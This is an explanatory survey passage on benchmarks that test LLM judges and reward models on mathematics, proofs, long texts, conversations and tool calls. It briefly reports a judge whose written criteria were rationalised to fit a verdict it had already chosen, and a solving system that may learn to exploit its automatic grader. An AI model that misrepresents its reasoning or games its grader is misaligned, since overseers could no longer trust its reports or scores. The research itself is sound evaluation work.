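The 70-billion-parameter reward model scores almost 4 points higher than the best RM-R1 judge on RewardBench but 13 points lower on RM-Bench. RM-Bench gives a reward model fewer style clues to exploit, so a judge that can solve the problem has the advantage. The best RM-R1 judge scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics and 74.1% on its code, compared with 73% and 63% for the previous best models. By the earlier rough calculation, it detected the error in about 84% of the mathematics pairs and 48% of the coding pairs.

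That skill is narrower than the averages suggest, as RM-R1 32B's near-chance score on ReasoningJudgeBench's specialist subjects showed. The starting model also matters a good deal. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists two RM-R1 judges with 7 billion parameters, one built on DeepSeek's version of Qwen and the other on Qwen2.5 Instruct. The DeepSeek-based judge scored 83.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics, and the Instruct-based judge scored 67.0%. On RewardBench's difficult chat, the DeepSeek-based judge scored 66.2% and the Instruct-based judge 74.6%. Practice at solving problems seems to have made the DeepSeek-based judge better at judging solutions but not at judging conversation.

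The same paper gives a reason to distrust the written reasoning, even when the verdict is right. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to list criteria, decide which response is better on each, and then pick a winner. They used a language model to compare its decisions with detailed human feedback.

| Training | Right final verdict | Right decision on a matched criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
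| Reinforcement learning, rewarding only the verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding the steps as well | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final verdict made the judge's verdicts slightly better but its decisions on individual criteria worse. The judge apparently learned to pick a winner first and then decide the criteria in that winner's favour. To reward the decisions on criteria, the researchers used a separate small model that was given one criterion at a time and never the judge's final choice. RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench can't detect this problem because they score only the verdict.

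### Scores on the older benchmarks in late 2026

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 28, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs from 17 sources, including four of the benchmarks described above. The judges are all open models, so the table doesn't include GPT-6, Claude or Gemini. Each judge saw each pair in only one order, and guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2, as pairs | RM-Bench, hardest pairing |
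|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.1% | 93.5% | 94.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.4% | 90.9% | 93.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91.7% | 89.6% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.1% | 88.3% | 94.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.1% | 81.2% | 89.6% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.3% | 71.4% | 89.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 92.1% | 66.9% | 87.7% | 61.5% |

Each column covers only part of a benchmark. Cao and colleagues set aside a quarter of their pairs for testing: 154 from JudgeBench, 286 from RM-Bench, 414 from RewardBench 2 and 1,120 from RewardBench. They had already screened all the pairs with Qwen3.5-27B, one of the judges. The 617 JudgeBench pairs they had before the split appear to combine those written by GPT-4o with those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used only the RM-Bench pairs that set a concise correct answer against an elaborate wrong one, and they turned RewardBench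 2's sets of four answers into pairs.

The paper prints each score with a second one beside it, which is easy to misread as the judge's result after some improvement. The first is the judge's own verdict. For the second, Cao and colleagues asked the judge which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail or factual accuracy, and fitted a formula to the benchmark's labels:

$$P(A \text{ is better}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\right)$$

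Here $d_k$ is 1 if the judge finds more of quality $k$ in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if its answer is unclear or changes with the order of the responses. The weights $w_k$ come from the other three-quarters of the pairs. So the second score measures how well a weighted list of qualities predicts the label.

On RM-Bench, the average score of all 21 judges rose from 65.1% to 94.4%, but this gain is almost no evidence about their reasoning. In the pairing used, the longer response is correct only 3.8% of the time, so always picking the shorter one would score about 96%. The formula could therefore produce the gain just by learning to prefer plain answers.

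On JudgeBench, the average fell from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Weak judges tended to improve, by as much as 16 points. A likely explanation is that a strong judge works out which answer is correct, and reducing its opinion to a list of qualities loses most of that information. The formula's 87 weights were also fitted to only 463 pairs, so some of the drop may be due to poor fitting.

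RewardBench is saturated. Ten of the 21 judges scored between 91.7% and 93.1% on it, a spread well within the margin of error. The same ten ranged from 66.9% to 93.5% on JudgeBench, so it can still separate judges with nearly the same RewardBench score. But JudgeBench is saturated at the top. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.6-27B differ by four pairs, and Kimi-K3 scored about as high as GPT-6 Astra did on GPT-4o's pairs, where faulty labels leave little room for a higher score.

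The two-response form of RewardBench 2 is close to saturated, with several judges scoring around 94%. The original version has four answers, and the solve-or-guess formula would convert 94% to about 91% there, so it may leave slightly more room for improvement. These open models still had room to improve on RM-Bench's hardest pairing, though closed models may have less.

Model size doesn't explain the judges' ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion parameters, scored ten points lower on JudgeBench than a Qwen model with 4 billion. Perhaps the DeepSeek model reasoned less before its verdicts, or gave more replies that the researchers' program couldn't read, which were counted as errors. Either would make its score hard to interpret without knowing the test settings.

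### When the judge can read the other model's reasoning

Reasoning models often show their working, and a judge can read it as evidence about the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether this makes judges more accurate. Ten judges marked answers as right or wrong, first from the answer alone and then with the full reasoning as well. Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 23.2% of the 500 factual questions taken from Natural Questions. The rates below are calculated from the paper's error figures.

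| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers accepted: answer alone | Right answers accepted: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The reasoning persuaded the weaker judges. In one example, the question is who appears in Green Day's video for "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B places the song on the wrong album, invents a connection between the band and a fan, checks itself and confirms the wrong name. Each step follows smoothly from the one before. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this reasoning.

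Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors, but the evidence for this is stronger for DeepSeek-V3.1 than for Claude. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because it rejected more answers, both right and wrong, in a set where most were wrong. It rejected 44% of the right answers after reading the reasoning, compared with 9% before. If half of the answers had been right, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's would have risen from 73% to 76%.

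On easy mathematics, by contrast, showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can raise its accuracy while making it worse at catching wrong answers. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 94% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it then accepted nearly all of them. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it.

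To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this set were right. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered GPT-4o's rate less, to 39.2%. Making the inserted sentences false had no consistent further effect. For example, GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers when all four sentences at the start were false (23.4%) than when all four were true.

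Fluent reasoning can therefore act as a new style confound. A stray remark about the Earth's orbit might reasonably make a reader trust a writer less, but it doesn't justify rejecting nearly every correct answer. Hiding the reasoning from the judge would remove this bias, but also some useful evidence. Matching the lengths of two responses wouldn't remove the bias, because their reasoning could still differ in fluency.

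Judges that reason before deciding may resist this better, but the experiment didn't test that, because all ten judges had to give their verdicts immediately. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Jayarao and colleagues padded the wrong answers in RewardBench. On difficult chat questions, Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 59.5% of the time in quick mode and 71.9% of the time in thinking mode, so padding changed more than a quarter of its verdicts even when it reasoned first.

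## Benchmarks with experts' marks on proofs and solution steps

A proof question may have no final answer to check, and even when it has one, a solution can reach it through faulty reasoning. Some benchmark builders therefore pay mathematicians to mark each step of a solution as right or wrong (*step-level labels*) or to grade the whole proof. A judge scores well only if its assessment of the reasoning agrees with theirs.

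Grading the argument as well as the final answer changes many labels on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts check 1,700 solutions with correct final answers, all written by open models. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to school word problems (GSM8K), 18.8% of those to ordinary competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two collections of olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, respectively). However, the analysis of 24 such solutions described earlier suggests that not every wrong step ruins an argument.

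### Three tasks and a measure

One ProcessBench problem is to find the whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which cos $n$° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and this leads to $n$ = 28 instead of 152.

Experts' marks make three tasks possible:

- *Find the first wrong step*, or say that there is none. Here the right reply is "the third".
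- *Mark every step* as right or wrong. The benchmark's builders must decide how to treat a step that follows logically from an earlier mistake.
- *Grade the whole proof*, either as right or wrong or on a scale of points.

Plain accuracy is misleading for these tasks when most steps are right. Several of the benchmarks use *balanced F1* instead. If $a$ is the share of right steps that the judge accepts and $b$ is the share of wrong steps that it catches, then

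$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This is the harmonic mean of the two shares, and it is low if either share is low. Suppose three judges mark the same 100 steps, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

| Imaginary judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Plain accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Almost never objects | 89 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 18 |
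| Checks the steps | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80 |

Ranking the judges by plain accuracy puts the only useful one last. When the task is to find the first wrong step, $a$ is the share of error-free solutions that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share of solutions with errors in which it correctly identifies the first wrong step.

### ProcessBench and DeltaBench

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models, and the judge has to find the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues chose this task because it is debatable whether the steps after an error count as correct. Three experts with doctoral-level training marked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added experts until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if no three of five agreed.

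In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. *Process reward models*, which score each step rather than the whole response, did worse. The best one that Zheng and colleagues tested from other developers scored 42.1. Developers often train such models without human labels, by estimating how often a step leads to the correct final answer. On hard problems, that method can reward wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues also trained a process reward model on human step labels, and it scored 56.5.

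*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which uses long chains of thought from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Its 1,236 items average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, and graduates in the relevant subjects marked each section. More than half of the items concern programming, natural science or general reasoning, so DeltaBench is much less mathematical than the other benchmarks here.

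In DeltaBench, the judge has to list every faulty section. Its score is an ordinary F1, which combines the share of faulty sections it caught with the share of its objections that matched the experts' marks. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 40.8. It caught 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of its objections matched. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 27.0, below the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

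Scores on DeltaBench have risen surprisingly little. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same measure. This is possibly because long solutions contain wrong steps that the model solving the problem later abandons, and a judge may reasonably ignore those steps even when an expert has marked them as errors.

### Hard2Verify: experts' marks on strong models' proofs

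By October 2025, the best models were writing proofs of gold-medal standard, while ProcessBench's solutions came from much weaker models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws on 80 problems from ten recent competitions, nearly half of them from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, divided into steps, without web search or code. The researchers removed garbled solutions and those with a few overlong steps, which left 200. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, so a judge usually can't compare a final answer with its own.

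Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of marking and three of review. On average, marking took 90 minutes and review 63, and the whole project took more than 500 hours. The annotators could consult the official solutions. They could also use language models as an aid, so some labels may contain errors that language models tend to make.

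The experts marked 1,080 steps as right and 780 as wrong. Under the strict marking rule, a step is wrong if it lacks a needed justification or rests on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic is sound. One early mistake can therefore produce many wrong steps, so many of the 780 are not separate mistakes. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely right, including four of the 72 written by Claude Sonnet 4.

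| Judge or process reward model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
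| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Strong and weak judges differ almost entirely in how well they judge wrong steps. GPT-4.1 accepts almost every step, and its plain accuracy works out at 63%, only five points above that of a judge that accepts them all. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. The annotators rejected the step, but ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

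Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had reached 78.3 on ProcessBench, the highest score for a process reward model at the time, but it scored 37.3 on the same task in this benchmark. Pandit and colleagues describe this as well below random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline is much too high for finding the first wrong step in a solution of about nine steps. A judge that outputs "no error" half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would pass 50% of the faultless solutions but pick the right step in only about 5% of the faulty ones. Its balanced F1 would be about 10.

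The judges also checked their own solutions. Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps a model got right when solving with the share it marked accurately when judging. The second share was usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a judge that accepts every step gets two equal shares, because the only steps it marks accurately are the ones it got right when solving. The second share is higher whenever the judge rejects more wrong steps than right ones, so a higher share is weak evidence that a model can check proofs it couldn't write.

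More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's score on marking every step from 61.5 at its lowest effort to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so several quick attempts can't replace a careful one.

### What a jury of judges adds

Wang and colleagues returned to Hard2Verify in August 2026 with newer models and a different way of combining them. Each judge first reads the solution alone and lists its defects, giving the step, an explanation and a severity for each. In one example, the solution claims that every root of a polynomial, apart from 1, has an absolute value below 1. The judge tries the simplest case, $r^2 + r - 2 = (r-1)(r+2)$, whose root at −2 disproves the claim.

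The judges then debate their lists under a moderator, which receives the debate but not the problem or the solution. In a cheaper version, a single model reads the solution and all the lists and writes the final list. The scores below are for marking every step, and the juries' scores come from the debate version.

| Judge or jury | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
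| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| Jury: the four models above and GLM-5.2 | 84.4 ± 2.5 |
| Jury: the same without GPT-5.4 | 81.7 ± 2.6 |
| Jury: five small and medium open models | 80.8 ± 3.0 |
| Jury: three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 82.3 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which Wang and colleagues calculated by resampling whole solutions, because steps within a solution aren't independent. For the other single judges, the intervals run from about ±3 to ±7 points. GPT-5.4's ten-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore credible, but the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance.

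A jury of GPT-5.4 and four other judges scored barely higher than GPT-5.4 alone. Where no judge dominated, juries scored 8 to 15 points higher than their best member, mainly because they caught more wrong steps. The gain didn't require different model families, since three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points higher than the best single copy. That jury cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

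Debate probably contributes little to the scores. Pooling all the objections without debate produced most of the gain, and it scored higher than debate in two of six juries. Requiring a majority to flag the same step scored 9 to 26 points lower than debate, because judges rarely pick the same steps. This may also help explain why majority voting failed in the earlier experiment.

Part of the jury's advantage may come from the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 with the simple prompt of Pandit and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points lower with the new prompt, but it is unlikely to be that much worse at checking proofs. The new prompt tells the judge to rate each objection for specificity from 1 to 5 and leave out anything below 4, which could make a cautious judge suppress valid objections. gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the simple prompt but at most 69.3 on its own with the new one.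 Wang and colleagues compare the prompts directly only for GPT-5.4, which lost little (85.3 to 83.9). Some of the errors that a jury recovers may therefore be ones that a single judge would have reported with a simpler prompt.

The simple prompt also gives the fairest comparison over time. GPT-5 scored 85.8 with it and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, so there is no sign of progress, although 200 solutions are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. Scores may have little room to rise because some labels are debatable.

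The written explanations have some value beyond the score. Wang and colleagues had a jury check 1,920 solutions by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super to problems from the 2026 AIME, and the jury flagged 877. When Nemotron retried those, it got 71.2% right if given only the locations of the faulty steps, and 76.2% if also given the explanations and severities. The jury had flagged about a third of the solutions with correct answers, but no expert checked whether those objections were sound.

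### Grading whole proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks from Google DeepMind. One of them, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 model-written proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems, each with an expert's mark from 0 to 7. The judge sees only the problem and the proof and chooses among four grades: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partly correct (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The proofs are split roughly equally among the four grades, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

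OpenAI's o3 chose the right grade most often, 54.0% of the time. The version of Gemini Deep Think that earned a gold-medal score at the IMO was right 50.2% of the time, but its mistakes were smaller, with an average error of 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points. Even a judge that always chose the right grade would have an average error of 3.9%, because each grade converts to a single number of points.

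The same team also built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results look much better but are not directly comparable. Across 14 models, its average marks had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' on the harder problems and 0.96 on the easier ones. The grader also received a reference solution and marking guidelines, and the correlations compare averages over 30 problems. If a grader's random error on one proof is typically 2 points, its error on an average of 30 is about 0.4 ($2/\sqrt{30}$). The models also differed greatly in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

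Such a grader can rank models reasonably well and still be unreliable on a particular proof. Luong and colleagues found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional solutions, and they recommend using it alongside human checking. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which presents a method for solving competition problems, uses this grader for most of its results but also has people mark some runs. It treats a gap between the grader's marks and the human marks as a possible sign that the solving system has learned to exploit the grader.

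Judges do better if they only have to accept or reject a proof. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested six models on IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over three prompts, scores ranged from 76.6% for the open Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

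On average, the smaller open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two large ones, but the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. When Naik and colleagues ran each judgment three times, the smaller models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict all three times up to 25 points less often. The prompt mattered even for strong models. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it made the model reject many correct proofs.

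When the judge accepted an error, it had often either repeated the flawed reasoning or filled a gap with its own argument and credited that argument to the proof. One prompt makes use of the second pattern by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial.

The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for a combination of prompts. The resulting method calls the same judge 12 times: five times with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as checking how the proof applies known theorems. It accepts a proof only if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the large models. Voting works better here than it did for steps because judges that fault different steps still all mark the proof as wrong. A cheap model with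 this set of prompts may therefore be good enough to screen proofs, at least olympiad proofs like those used in the search.

### Solutions written by people

All the solutions in the benchmarks so far came from language models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems on subjects such as trigonometry and derivatives. For comparison, language models playing students wrote another 224 answers to the same problems, and the same experts marked both sets. Four LLM judges then marked every answer, using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme.

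| Judge | Same mark as expert: model-written | Same mark as expert: students' | Off by 2 points or more: model-written | Off by 2 points or more: students' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work. Ambiguous marking rules can't explain much of this, because a second person who marked 50 of the students' answers gave the same mark 82% of the time and was never off by two points. Gemini 3 Pro made 64 large errors. In 26 of them, it misjudged how serious a mistake was, often giving partial credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation. In another 20, it was typically too lenient about gaps in the logic.

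Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied mistakes than models do. In their analysis, students' errors varied more in meaning, and a small language model assigned lower probabilities to the students' next steps. Rewriting the answers in a different style did not close the gap. Another possible cause is the distribution of marks, since a set with more answers that are either perfect or worthless is easier to mark exactly. The size of the gap is also uncertain because there were only 14 problems. Even so, a judge that grades models' proofs well may not grade a class fairly.

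### What the experts' marks cost

Marking Hard2Verify took about two and a half hours of expert time per solution. At that rate, marking both responses in all 1,483 pairs of ReasoningJudgeBench would take about 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. DeltaBench was much cheaper, at about $15 per item, but still cost more than $18,000 in total. Expert-marked sets are often small because of this expense, which is easiest to justify for proofs and for training in which the reasoning itself matters.

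The experts also disagree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because too few experts gave the same answer. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%. Discarding disputed cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably removes some of the solutions that are hardest to judge. A high score on ProcessBench is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model judges subtle cases, for which people may most want help.

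The concentration on mathematics is harder to fix with money. Mathematicians largely share a standard for when a step follows, whereas doctors or lawyers might accept different inferences from the same facts. DeltaBench gives some reason to doubt that results in mathematics carry over to other subjects. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B on the benchmark's mathematics problems, 27.0 to 21.5, but lower on its general reasoning problems, 27.5 to 39.2. The kinds of error also differed between subjects. In physics, chemistry and biology, more than a third of the errors were misunderstood concepts and wrong facts, and a judge can't find a wrong fact by checking whether one line follows from another.

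## Benchmarks for long texts, conversations and agents' work

Responses in LLMBar are typically about 49 tokens long, or two or three sentences. Developers now also use judges to evaluate research reports, long conversations and the work of *agents*, models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching the web or running programs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in the responses of several older benchmarks and built a new one, LongJudgeBench, from much longer texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*.

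| Benchmark | Median response | Mean response |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 49 | 106 |
| RewardBench | 115 | 195 |
| MT-Bench | 142 | 194 |
| RewardBench 2 | 265 | 312 |
| JudgeBench | 387 | 446 |
| LongJudgeBench | 1,693 to 35,949, depending on the part | 9,250 |

Longer material gives a judge more to read and often changes what it has to decide. Whether a final answer is correct doesn't depend on length, but two experts may disagree about which of two long reports is better. A judge can therefore score low on these benchmarks because the reasoning is hard, the material is long, or the labels are uncertain.

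### Reports, surveys and stories

LongJudgeBench has 1,944 expert-labeled items from six collections. Judges score, compare or rank the texts, depending on the collection. The accuracies below are averages over eight judges, with Qwen3-32B counted twice because it ran both with and without thinking. The last column shows the accuracy of judges that also received a reference, such as a model answer or an expert's report.

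| Material | Mean length in tokens | Simple prompt | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Research reports, existing set | 18,013 | 54.8% | 62.7% |
| Research reports, new set | 10,131 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 57.7% | – |
| Reasoning with a final answer | 3,053 | 54.9% | 81.7% |

The reference helped most with the reasoning texts, where the judge only has to mark the final answer as correct or incorrect. Comparing that answer with the reference is easy, so the main difficulty was evidently working out the right answer. The reasoning texts account for about three-quarters of the average improvement from references.

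For research reports, a list of criteria was more useful, raising average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on the existing set and from 41.8% to 47.9% on the new set. Some judges seem to overrate reports for their broad coverage. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens on software and general methods but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

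Chen and colleagues compare the overall average of 56.4% with a chance level of 50%. For some of the collections, chance is lower than 50%, because a judge must also declare a tie when the experts scored two texts equally. The 42% on the new reports may therefore not be worse than guessing, even though it is below 50%.

When Chen and colleagues sorted each collection by length, four strong judges became less accurate on longer texts in the new reports, the surveys and the reasoning problems, but not on creative writing or medical reviews. The surveys can also exceed a judge's input limit, which the benchmark counts as an error, because a judge ranks four at once, or about 115,000 tokens on average. With the simple prompt, thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 54.6% to 49.8%, and the surveys account for the whole drop.

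On creative-writing pairs, Kimi-K2.6 chose the same position after the order was swapped only 10.6% of the time, against 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini, yet its accuracy was only about five points higher (55.9% to 51.1%). Kimi's choices appear to be stable but often differ from those of the human labellers. Because the labels for creative writing record taste, this isn't clearly a failure of reasoning.

*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LRBench, which is closer to a test of reasoning over long contexts. It has more than 100,000 items from medicine, law and academic reviewing, labelled for violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, groundedness, fairness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Leading judges struggled to find subtle reasoning errors. The researchers also trained a judge to search over several turns, and it did better than judges that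 answered in one turn.

LRBench is so large that it is hard to know how far to trust its labels. At the rate of Hard2Verify's experts, labelling 100,000 items would take 250,000 hours, so models presumably did much of the work. An overall score would mix reasoning with helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results for logical correctness and groundedness are better measures of reasoning.

### Conversations with one planted flaw

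In a conversation, an assistant can contradict an earlier answer or forget an instruction from the first message, mistakes that a benchmark of single responses can't contain. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, generate pairs of conversations about the same source material, drawn from machine learning papers, biomedical research or company filings. In one conversation, the assistant makes a single mistake in a single turn. There are seven kinds:

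- contradicting an earlier statement
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled reply
- inventing an answer that the source doesn't contain
- forgetting an instruction
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing a question that the source answers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first writes an outline of each conversation and then the conversation itself. Both the better and the worse conversation include a situation that could tempt the assistant into the planted mistake. For example, if the mistake is an invented answer, the user asks an unanswerable question in both conversations, and in the better one the assistant admits that the source doesn't contain the answer. If only the worse conversation included such a question, a judge could identify it by the question alone.

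GPT-5.5 is then given the pair and the planned flaw, and checks that the outlines are coherent, that the flaw appears only in the planned turn, and that the source supports every other claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed.

A judge's verdict counts as correct only if the judge identifies the better conversation, the faulty turn and the kind of mistake. With two conversations of six turns each and seven kinds of mistake, a random guess would be right about once in 84 attempts, so guessing adds little to a judge's score.

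Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges on the Elo scale from chess, much as Chatbot Arena rates models, but matched each judge against the conversation pairs. A correct verdict counts as a win for the judge and a wrong one as a win for the pair, so each pair also gets a difficulty rating. The last column below converts some of the ratings into a more concrete figure.

| Judge | Rating | Chance of being right on a pair that GPT-5.5 gets right half the time |
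|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second on RankJudge largely because it generated the test conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first, and the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. On JudgeBench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on pairs it had generated itself, which contained its real mistakes. In RankJudge, the generator makes the mistake on purpose, so the mistake probably matches what the same model would judge to be evasion or contradiction.

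Opus 4.7 also ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four revised prompts didn't close the gap. Tang and colleagues call this a limit on capability, but they also note that the model sets its own thinking length and reached verdicts too quickly. It used only 549 tokens per pair. "A limit on effort" seems more accurate, especially since the older Opus 4.6 did much better.

The labels are fairly reliable, but less so for the hardest pairs, which matter most. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 faulty or ambiguous, mostly among the hardest. They dropped those 17 and the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, which removed many bad labels but probably some good hard pairs too. Weak judges often named the wrong kind of mistake, and the weakest overused "evasion" by almost 42 percentage points. But leaving the kind of mistake out of the scoring barely changed the ranking,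 so the judges differ mainly in whether they can find the flaw.

### Tool calls with and without a reference solution

An agent asked to order a laptop if one is in stock must call the stock-checking tool before the ordering tool. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 3,808 sets of requests and tools of this kind. Each correct sequence of calls is paired with an easy, a medium and a hard request. The researchers made the requests harder by making them more ambiguous.

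A program compares the agent's calls with the correct sequence and gives four marks between 0 and 1, for the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request they cover. The judge marks the same four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1, either with the correct sequence in front of it or without. If $p_m$ is the program's mark on quality $m$ and $\ell_m$ is the judge's, the alignment score for one request is

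$$100\left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}|p_m - \ell_m|\right)$$

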